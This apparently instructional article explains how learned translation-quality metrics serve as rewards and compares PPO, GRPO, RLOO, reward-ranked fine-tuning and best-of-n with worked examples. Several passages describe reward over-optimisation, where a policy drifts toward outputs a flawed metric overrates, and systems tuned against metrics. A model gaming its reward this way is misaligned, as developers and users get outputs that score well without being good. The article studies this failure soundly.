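# Fine-tuning text generators with learned quality metrics: PPO, reward-ranked fine-tuning and best-of-n selection compared

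## Learned quality metrics and their use as rewards

A learned quality metric is a neural network that predicts the score a human rater would give to a text. Machine translation has unusually well-developed metrics because the field has collected human ratings of translations for many years, above all at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Researchers first trained these networks to compare translation systems cheaply. Later they began to use the scores to improve the systems, by choosing which sentence pairs a model trains on, which of its own outputs it learns to repeat, or which of several candidates the user receives. Developers of assistant models do something similar when they try to maximise the score from a reward model, a network that scores an input and output together.

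### How a translation model learns and writes

A neural translation model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given a source sentence $x$ and the translation so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a translation $y$ gives the probability of the whole translation, $p_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over outputs is called a policy.

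The standard way to set the weights is maximum likelihood. Developers take sentences with human translations and adjust $\theta$ so that the human translations become more probable. For a translation of $L$ tokens, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_0,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

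with the source sentence left implicit. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to each token of the human translation. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to an existing model and a new set of target texts.

This loss has two weaknesses. First, the model always continues a correct human prefix during training, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Second, the loss doesn't account for how serious an error is, so replacing a word with a harmless synonym can be penalized as much as leaving out the word "not".

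A trained model needs a procedure for turning probabilities into text. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends several partial translations at each step and keeps the best few. Both approximate the most probable translation. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different translations. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The model divides its raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so values below 1 favour the likely tokens and values above 1 flatten the distribution. Developers often exclude the least likely tokens as well. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

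The most probable translation is not always the best one. Suppose a model gives ten good translations of a sentence a probability of 0.06 each and one mistranslation 0.08. A perfect search for the most probable translation returns the mistranslation, even though the good translations have a combined probability of 0.6. Likelihood can also favor translations that are too short. A truncated translation of three tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of 0.125, while a complete one of ten tokens at 0.8 each has only 0.107. Practical systems correct for length, with varying success. Finally, likelihood measures how closely a translation resembles the training texts, and large collections gathered from the web include many poor translations.

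A model's probability is still informative about translation quality. When Ramos and colleagues compared sampling with beam search, which looks for high-probability outputs, the sampled candidates generally scored lower on the quality metrics they used. But a model can generate better translations than the one it outputs, and finding them requires a measure of quality other than the model's own probability.

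### From human ratings to COMET-QE

Such a measure starts with human ratings. The simplest protocol is Direct Assessment (DA), in which a rater scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. Raters differ in strictness, so researchers often convert the scores to z-scores, which express each rating as a distance from that rater's average. DA is relatively cheap, but Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, point out that a single number gives no information about the errors behind it.

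In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark each error and give it a category and a severity, and a formula computes the score from these annotations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes a version in which a minor error generally adds one penalty point and a major error five. A translation with one major and two minor errors thus has a penalty of 7, and lower is better. Some publications negate the score, so that higher is better. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a lighter protocol, annotators mark errors without categorizing them and then set a slider between 0 and 100.

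COMET-QE is an automatic metric trained on ratings like these. It performs quality estimation (QE), which means predicting translation quality without a human reference translation. It uses a multilingual encoder, a network pretrained on text in many languages that converts sentences into vectors. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, even across languages. The encoder processes the source and the translation separately. COMET-QE then concatenates the two vectors with their element-by-element product and difference, and passes the result through a small regression network that outputs a single score, $f(x,y)$. Training minimises the squared gap $(f(x,y)-h)^2$ between this score and the human score $h$ over a large set of rated translations.

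COMET-QE is attractive as a reward because it works without a reference translation. It can therefore score any translation of any source sentence, including the thousands of new ones that a model produces during training.

COMET-QE refers to several checkpoints, or saved versions of the trained network. The checkpoint wmt20-comet-qe-da learned from Direct Assessments (DA), so it approximates a rater's overall impression. For wmt21-comet-qe-mqm, the developers tuned a model of the same family further on MQM scores, so it approximates a weighted count of errors. The two score on different scales, so a gain of 0.05 on one doesn't correspond to a fixed gain on the other. Training starts with DA ratings because they are plentiful, while MQM ratings are expensive and cover few language pairs.

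MetricX-25, a later metric from Google, uses an explicit version of this recipe. According to Lavie and colleagues, the first stage trains the network on z-scored DA ratings. The second trains it on a mix of MQM scores and DA ratings rescaled to the MQM range, and a label in the input marks which type of score to predict.

### The other metrics

Several other metrics appear throughout the literature, and they do not all point in the same direction.

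BLEU measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in a human reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short. chrF compares sequences of characters instead, so it penalizes differences in inflection less. Higher scores are better for both. Neither metric is trained, and both give lower scores to correct translations that use different words from the reference.

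COMET, usually in the version COMET-22, works like COMET-QE but takes a reference as a third input. COMETKiwi, its reference-free counterpart from 2022 and a successor to COMET-QE, encodes source and translation together instead of separately. BLEURT encodes the translation together with the reference, without the source. xCOMET outputs a quality score and also marks the spans it classifies as errors, with their severity. Higher scores are better for all four. MetricX, which comes in versions with and without a reference, predicts an error penalty between 0 and 25, so lower is better, and using it as a reward requires flipping the sign.

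A newer approach does not use the rating data. The GEMBA metric in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) is a score obtained by prompting a GPT model, on a scale from 0 to 100 in its main version.

### How well the metrics agree with people

WMT tests metrics at two levels. At the system level, it checks whether a metric ranks whole translation systems in the same order as human raters do. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the humans rank the same way. Recent WMT tasks use soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also accounts for the statistical confidence of each ranking. For every pair of systems, SPA computes one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's scores, and gives the metric a score of 1 minus the absolute difference between them. *Which Metrics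 Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calls this a heuristic measure of agreement, since p-values are not effect sizes.

Segment-level evaluation compares two translations of the same segment, which is a sentence or short paragraph. The current measure is how often the metric matches the human judgment that one translation is better than, worse than or equal to the other. Differences in the metric's score below a calibrated threshold count as ties.

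The 2025 task covered 16 language pairs. These are averages from Lavie and colleagues over the 14 pairs that had reference translations:

| Metric | Uses a reference | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, prompted as a judge | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
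| MetricX-25-Ref | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Control: translation only | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Control: source only | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The source-only control gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it always declares a tie, and its 0.193 implies that human raters tied about one pair in five. A metric that never declared ties and guessed at random would therefore get about 0.40, so 0.48 or even 0.55 is only modestly better than chance.

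COMETKiwi-22 also scored slightly below the control that has no access to the source sentence. On this test, comparing the translation with its source gave COMETKiwi-22 no advantage over a network that judges the translation alone.

The metrics did worse than in earlier years, and the organisers do not fully understand why. They chose difficult source texts, used longer, paragraph-like segments and added languages such as Maasai and Bhojpuri. Many of the trained metrics had little such text in their training data. Some of the translation systems had also been tuned against the metrics being tested. When Lavie and colleagues included only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, the system-level figure for COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that for COMETKiwi-22 rose by only 0.025. Tuning therefore explains part of the weakness, but probably not most of it for COMETKiwi-22, which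 is reference-free.

The older figures for COMET-QE itself look better, but they come from an easier test, the WMT22 data, which has three well-resourced language pairs. Kocmi and Federmann report that COMET-QE ordered 78.1% of system pairs correctly. For single segments they give Kendall's tau, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. COMET-QE's tau was between 0.28 and 0.36, which means that, leaving ties aside, it ordered 64% to 68% of pairs correctly.

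The 2026 task changed the human evaluation again, using contrastive ESA for the first time, a protocol in which annotators evaluate several translations at once (Garland and Berger, 2026, *Pterodactyl*). The organisers reported that compact open models are competitive quality evaluators, according to the title of their findings paper in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in May in *CompactQE*, where open models with under 30 billion parameters beat traditional neural metrics at the system level.

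The size of a metric matters when it is used as a reward, because training runs it constantly. Garland and Berger designed their entry to be cheap, but it still used 68 million input tokens of GPT-5.4 to score the official test data once.

### Why accuracy on single sentences matters

A metric can rank systems well but judge individual sentences poorly, because a system's score is an average over many sentences. If the random errors on individual sentences are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in an average over 1,000 sentences has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. In the reference-free version of GEMBA, for example, GPT-4 gave about 60% of all segments a score of 95, which makes the metric nearly useless for choosing between two decent translations of one sentence. It still ranked systems better than the other reference-free metrics did, which Kocmi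 and Federmann explain by the better systems receiving more 95s.

Averaging helps much less when a metric is used as a reward. When a system picks the best of 20 candidates for one sentence, it compares 20 individual scores, and the winner tends to be a candidate that the metric has overrated. Gradient updates average over many samples, which partly cancels random errors but not systematic ones. If a metric overrates translations with some recognisable property, every update pushes the policy a little further towards that property, and in the worst case towards bad translations that score well.

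Even in evaluation, averaging a metric's scores over more sentences narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the metric's bias. When Gao and colleagues used GEMBA's scores alone to estimate the quality difference between pairs of systems, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference in human scores only about 30% of the time. They also found substantial bias with MetricX for some pairs of systems.

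Metrics systematically miss some gross errors. In 2025 some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could flag translations that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. For English to Serbian, a second human annotator had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 86%, compared with 55% for COMETKiwi-22, 51% for MetricX-25-QE and 17% for chrF. A translation model trained with such a metric as its reward would get only a weak signal that it was writing in the wrong alphabet.

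The problem is worst in languages with little data. Sindhujan and colleagues note that language models used for quality estimation struggle to match human judgement in low-resource languages and often do worse there than encoder-based metrics such as COMETKiwi. The reward is therefore often least reliable in the languages where a translation model could improve most.

### Reward models trained on preferences

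Developers of assistant models rarely have an archive of graded answers to build on. They collect comparisons instead: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model $r$ then learns to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_l$. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability of the human choice to

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

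where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so the training data do not determine whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 1 on another. This does not matter when choosing among answers to one prompt, but it makes it harder to justify discarding every training pair that scores below a single threshold. Such a threshold is better suited to a metric fitted to ratings, which has a fixed scale across inputs, than to a reward model trained only on comparisons.

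The two kinds of model also usually differ in their training data. Assistant developers can collect comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train. Using an existing translation metric saves the cost of new annotation, but the metric was trained on ratings of other people's systems from past years. COMET-22, for example, was trained mainly on WMT data from 2017 to 2019. A policy that changes a lot during training may produce text unlike anything in that data.

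A metric can be trained on both ratings and preferences, since ratings can be converted into preferences. *LocQE* (2026) trains its metric for software and product texts on continuous scores and on preference pairs derived from them. Two translations of the same segment form a pair if their z-scores differ by more than one standard deviation, but a translation with a raw score of 98 or more is never used as the rejected one. Converting preferences into ratings is harder, because a comparison does not record whether both texts were good or both were bad.

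### The common objective

Whatever the origin of the score, the aim is the same. Write $R(x,y)$ for the reward of output $y$ on input $x$. The goal is to find weights that maximise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y|x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

which is the average score of the policy's own outputs over the inputs of interest. Suppose the policy produces one translation with a score of 0.6 in 70% of cases and another with a score of 0.9 in the remaining 30%. The expected reward is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, it rises to 0.81.

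Maximum likelihood training needs a human translation for every sentence and rewards only agreement with it, while training on expected reward can credit any translation the model generates, including one that is better than the reference. However, $R$ alone then defines what counts as good. The objective is maximized when the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output for each input, whether or not a reader would agree with the score.

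The score can be used before, during or after training, and Ramos and colleagues tested all three. Before training, a developer can score existing sentence pairs and keep only the good ones. The loss remains maximum likelihood, so this raises the expected reward indirectly, through better examples. During training, the score can guide the weight updates, either as the reward in an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) or by selecting which of the model's own samples it trains on next. After training, the system can generate several candidates for each input and return the one with the highest score. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the system must generate and score the extra candidates for every request.

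## How PPO, reward-ranked fine-tuning, best-of-n selection and filtering use the same score

An example with only four possible outputs is small enough to work out exactly what each method does with a metric's score. Suppose a translation model can produce four translations of a certain sentence:

| Translation | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.80 | +0.07 |
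| C | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.90 | +0.17 |

The expected reward is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.73. The advantage in the last column is each reward minus this average. A search for the most probable translation returns A, which scores slightly below average, while the best-scoring translation, D, appears in only one sample in ten. For now, we assume that all four scores are accurate.

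### The policy gradient

To raise the expected reward by gradient ascent, a program needs its derivative with respect to the weights $\theta$. The reward of a given translation doesn't depend on the weights. They affect the expected reward only by changing how probable each translation is. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the derivative for one source sentence is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

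The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a program can estimate it by generating translations, scoring them, multiplying each score by the gradient of that translation's log-probability, and averaging the results. This is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same gradient, so REINFORCE amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own outputs, with each output weighted by its reward.

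The rewards in the example are all positive, so a single sample of C would make C more probable, even though it is the worst of the four. Over many samples this cancels out, because samples of the other translations raise their probabilities more and the probabilities must sum to 1. But each update is very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, since $\sum_y p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta = \nabla\sum_y p_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$. If the baseline is the expected reward, each sample is weighted by its advantage, and a sample of C makes C less probable.

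If each of the four translations had its own logit (an adjustable number that the model converts into a probability), the expected gradient for that logit would be the probability times the advantage: −0.012 for A, +0.021 for B, −0.026 for C and +0.017 for D. B's logit rises fastest, even though D's advantage is more than twice as large, because the policy samples B three times as often. Policy gradients are therefore slow to promote rare translations, and they cannot directly promote one that the policy never samples.

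The formula also assumes that the translations are random samples. Ramos and colleagues instead generated their PPO training translations with beam search, because it gave higher-scoring candidates. Beam search returns the same few high-probability translations each time, so their gradient estimate can differ from the true gradient even on average.

### PPO

REINFORCE also wastes samples, because each update changes the policy and, strictly speaking, the program then has to discard its samples and generate new ones. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed PPO to make several updates from each batch without moving the policy far from the version that generated the batch.

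When developers apply PPO to text, they usually treat each token as a separate action. For each token, the program computes the ratio between its probability under the updated policy and its probability under the old one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

It then maximises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

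where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of the token and the clip function cuts off the ratio at $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

Suppose each translation in the example is a single action. If the batch contains D, the objective grows as D becomes more probable until its probability reaches 0.12, a ratio of 1.2, and is flat beyond that. For C, which has a negative advantage, the objective stops growing once its probability falls to 0.16. The minimum in the formula matters when an update moves a probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of D fell to 0.05, the ratio would be 0.5. The unclipped term would be 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.085 and the clipped one 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.136. The formula takes the smaller, unclipped term, so the gradient still raises the probability of D.

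On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Language models seem to need clipping less, because they start from a well-trained policy. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that less than 5% of the loss was clipped on average and that removing the clipping made no meaningful difference. However, in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that clipping does matter. They used the same ratios to correct for reused samples in reward-ranked fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and without clipping this did worse than using no ratios at all. They suspect that the rare ratios far from 1 cause most of the harm.

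PPO gets its advantages from a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished translation. Suppose that A and C begin with one word and B and D with another. A perfect critic would predict 0.73 before the first word. After the word shared by B and D, it would predict (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.90) / 0.4 = 0.825. The first word of D raises the predicted reward by 0.095, and the rest of D adds 0.075 to reach its actual reward of 0.90. The two gains sum to D's advantage of 0.17.

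Real critics make errors, so PPO implementations use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which controls how far to trust them. Write $V_t$ for the critic's prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ for any reward received at that token. With no discounting of later rewards,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,\qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the first word of D gets only the immediate change in the prediction, 0.095. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets the full difference between the final reward and the initial prediction, 0.17. Low values of $\lambda$ reduce noise but let the critic's errors bias the gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest rewards with $\lambda = 1$ and steadily lower ones as they reduced it, which suggests that the critic's predictions for partial texts were of little use in their setting.

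One iteration of PPO has these steps:

1. Generate a translation for each source sentence in a batch, and store the probability of every token.
2. Score the complete translations with the metric, and subtract a penalty at each token for departing from the starting model.
3. Compute the advantages from these rewards and the critic's predictions.
4. Go through the batch several times, updating the policy with the clipped objective and the critic with a squared-error loss.
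5. Make the updated policy the new "old" policy and generate the next batch.

PPO typically requires four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and an unchanged copy of the starting model for the penalty. Training the policy and the critic also takes memory for gradients and the optimizer's running statistics.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one iteration but not how far it moves over many. In the example, the expected reward is highest when the policy gives D a probability of 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, attribute this collapse to the objective itself, so a better algorithm would only reach it sooner.

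Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence from the starting policy $p_0$:

$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows when the trained policy often produces outputs that the starting policy rarely produced. Maximising $J_\beta$ is the same as maximising the expected value of a modified reward, $R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}$. In PPO, each token receives its share of the logarithm as a penalty, and the last token also receives the metric's score.

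This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by an exponential of the reward and normalising:

$$p^*(y|x)=\frac{p_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

As *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows in a short proof, substituting this into the objective gives

$$J_\beta = \beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^*)$$

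The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals 0 only if $p_\theta = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the only maximum.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the factors for A, B, C and D are $e^7$, $e^8$, $e^6$ and $e^9$. After normalisation the probabilities are 0.197, 0.402, 0.036 and 0.364. The expected reward is 0.809 and the KL divergence from the starting distribution is 0.388. At this point all four translations have the same modified reward, 0.771. D's reward of 0.90 is reduced by a penalty of 0.129 because D has become 3.6 times as probable, while C gets a bonus of 0.171 because it has become less probable. No translation has an advantage over another, so training stops changing the probabilities. An actual PPO run only approaches this point, and developers may stop it well before.

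Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the rewards as the evidence. They concede that keeping the whole distribution matters less in translation than in open-ended generation, since the user sees only one translation. The full distribution still has uses, such as measuring the model's uncertainty, and some decoding methods depend on it.

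The right value of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the metric. If all rewards in the example were half as large, the same $\beta$ of 0.1 would give D a probability of 0.211 instead of 0.364. The two COMET-QE checkpoints use different scales, so a developer who switches between them has to tune $\beta$ again.

### GRPO

The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it is difficult to train. It has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward model typically scores only the finished text. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces the critic with a group of samples. The program generates $G$ outputs for the same input, scores them, and computes

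$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of output $i$ receives this advantage, and the rest of the objective is PPO's clipped formula. If the group for the example sentence is A, A, B and D, the mean reward is 0.775 and the standard deviation is 0.083, so the two copies of A get −0.90, B gets +0.30 and D gets +1.51. In a group of one B and three Ds, B would get a negative advantage. Because an output's advantage depends on the rest of its group, more samples give a better estimate, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.

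Removing the critic leaves the policy, the starting model and the reward model. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss, which keeps the penalty out of the advantage calculation.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward-dependent part of GRPO's objective insensitive to the metric's scale, but it also magnifies small differences. If a group consists of two translations with scores of 0.801 and 0.799, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 0.9 and 0.1. A metric that often misorders similar translations would then produce large updates from noise. Xiong and colleagues found that this normalisation had little effect on results, but their reward was whether a mathematical answer was correct, so such near-ties could not occur.

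GRPO also has a problem with output length. It averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so each token in a long output has less weight, and a bad long output is penalised less per token than an equally bad short one. *OR Else* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant with a corrected objective, as a response to a bias in GRPO that can favour longer outputs.

The leave-one-out baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues tested under the name RLOO, is a simpler way to use a group. The program subtracts the average of the other rewards in the group from each reward, without rescaling the result. For A, A, B and D this gives −0.10, −0.10, +0.03 and +0.17. RLOO also treats the whole output as one action, so it needs no advantage estimates for individual tokens.

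### Best-of-n selection

A system that uses best-of-n samples $n$ translations of a sentence and returns

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} R(x,y)$$

Sampling and selection together behave like a new policy, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ samples do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. If no two outputs have the same reward, the probability of returning $y$ is therefore

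$$p^{(n)}(y|x)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

In the example, the order from worst to best is C, A, B, D, and the values of $F$ are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Best-of-4 returns D with probability $1-0.9^4=0.344$, B with $0.9^4-0.6^4=0.527$, A with 0.128 and C with 0.002. The expected reward is 0.821.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so halving them or applying any other increasing function doesn't change which candidate it selects. The metric's scale needs no adjustment, but best-of-n also ignores how much better one candidate is than another. According to *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), best-of-n is the exact solution of a KL-penalised problem in which the reward is essentially $\log F(y)$ and the penalty weight $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$, so a larger $n$ corresponds to a weaker penalty.

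### How far best-of-n moves from the starting policy

Researchers often compare methods by the reward they reach at a given KL divergence. For best-of-n, they have long calculated this divergence as $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, with natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. For $n=4$ it gives 0.636, while the exact value, calculated from the probabilities in the example above, is 0.567.

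The derivation begins by replacing translations with random numbers. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, in order of reward, each as long as the probability of its translation: C from 0 to 0.2, A from 0.2 to 0.6, B from 0.6 to 0.9, and D from 0.9 to 1. Sampling a translation is then the same as drawing a uniform random number $u$ and looking up its segment. Best-of-n draws $n$ such numbers and keeps the largest. The largest is below $v$ with probability $v^n$, so its density is $nv^{n-1}$, while the density of a single draw is 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between the two is

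$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log\big(nv^{n-1}\big)\,dv=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log v\,dv=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

since the last integral equals $-1/n$.

This figure, 0.636, is the divergence between the random numbers, but the reader sees only the translation, which reveals the segment and not the exact number. Losing this detail can reduce a KL divergence but never increase it, a result called the data processing inequality. Within D's segment, the density of the largest of four numbers rises from 2.9 to 4, but translation D just becomes 3.4 times as probable as before. That variation counts towards 0.636 but not towards 0.567, the divergence between the translations. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the argument to a broader class of rewards and showed that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs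 and the distribution of their rewards has no jumps.

For long texts the formula is usually accurate, because no single output is likely. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two samples are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error for best-of-16 is below 0.0005. The formula is less accurate for short sentences with few reasonable translations. In the example, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 10 = 2.30$, which corresponds to always returning D, while the formula grows without limit. At $n=64$ the formula gives 3.17 and the true value is 2.29. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at around $n=20$ for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", with the model's own log-likelihood as the reward. Comparisons that rely on the formula therefore overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n.

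Best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. In the example, the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 0.08$ has a divergence of 0.571, almost the same as best-of-4, and an expected reward of 0.826, compared with 0.821 for best-of-4.

### Reward-ranked fine-tuning

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) moves the sampling and selection of best-of-n into training, so that the finished model can produce a good translation in one attempt. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, describe a loop of three steps:

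1. Sample $K$ outputs from the current policy for each input in a batch.
2. Score them and keep only the highest-scoring one, $y^*(x)$.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the pairs $(x, y^*(x))$, then return to the first step with the new policy.

The loss in the third step is the ordinary one from supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{x}\log p_\theta\big(y^*(x)\mid x\big)$$

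Reward-ranked fine-tuning uses no critic or clipping. Generating, scoring and training are separate stages, so a developer can load one model at a time. Dong and colleagues also describe an optional KL penalty, which ranks the samples by $R-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_0}$ instead of $R$. The penalty also requires the starting model $p_0$, but only during ranking.

RAFT can also be seen as a policy gradient method. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) calls it a variant of REINFORCE in which the reward is either 1 or 0. For the group A, A, B and D, the methods multiply the gradient of each sample's log-probability by these weights:

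| Method | A | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| REINFORCE with the true average | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.17 |
| GRPO | −0.90 | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.51 |
| RAFT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

RAFT ignores B, although B is better than average. It also fine-tunes on A with full weight in the 12.8% of groups of four where A is the best candidate, even though A's reward is below average. If all four samples are A, RAFT makes A more probable, whereas the GRPO advantages are all zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A still becomes much rarer overall under RAFT, because its share of the training examples is far below its original 40%.

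The lack of negative weights affects longer training. In mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 52.3% for RAFT, 52.5% for PPO and 56.3% for GRPO. A version of RAFT with PPO's ratios and clipping reached 56.1%, closing most of the gap to GRPO without any negative examples.

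### Why repeated rounds act like a larger n

The training examples in the first round of RAFT are samples from the best-of-$K$ policy. Suppose fine-tuning fits them perfectly, so that the new policy has exactly the best-of-4 probabilities: 0.344 for D, 0.527 for B, and so on. The chance that a sample scores no higher than B was originally 0.9 and is now $0.9^4=0.656$. The second round takes the best of four samples from this new policy. All four score no higher than B with probability $(0.9^4)^4=0.9^{16}=0.185$, so D is selected with probability 0.815, as in best-of-16 from the original policy. The expected reward is 0.881.

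Sessa and colleagues note that $M$ perfect rounds with $n$ samples each are equivalent to one selection from $n^M$ samples. Adding rounds therefore increases the pressure towards high scores much faster than adding candidates does. Starting from one round with 4 candidates, doubling the candidates gives best-of-8, while adding a second round gives best-of-16 and a third gives best-of-64, at which point D has a probability of 0.999.

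Actual training falls well short of this. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 8 candidates and 10 iterations with one of its models. With perfect fitting, this would be equivalent to best-of-$8^{10}$, or choosing the best of about a billion samples. But each iteration used only 1,024 source sentences with one selected translation each, and the model had to generalise from those to all others. Sampling was also done at a temperature of 0.85, which favours outputs that are already likely.

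According to Sessa and colleagues, fine-tuning on the winners minimises the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p^{(n)}\|p_\theta)$, which is large if the model gives a low probability to any output that best-of-n often selects. A model that can't fit the best-of-n distribution exactly therefore tends to spread its probability too widely. Their method combines this loss with the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^{(n)})$, which penalises the model for giving probability to outputs that best-of-n would rarely select.

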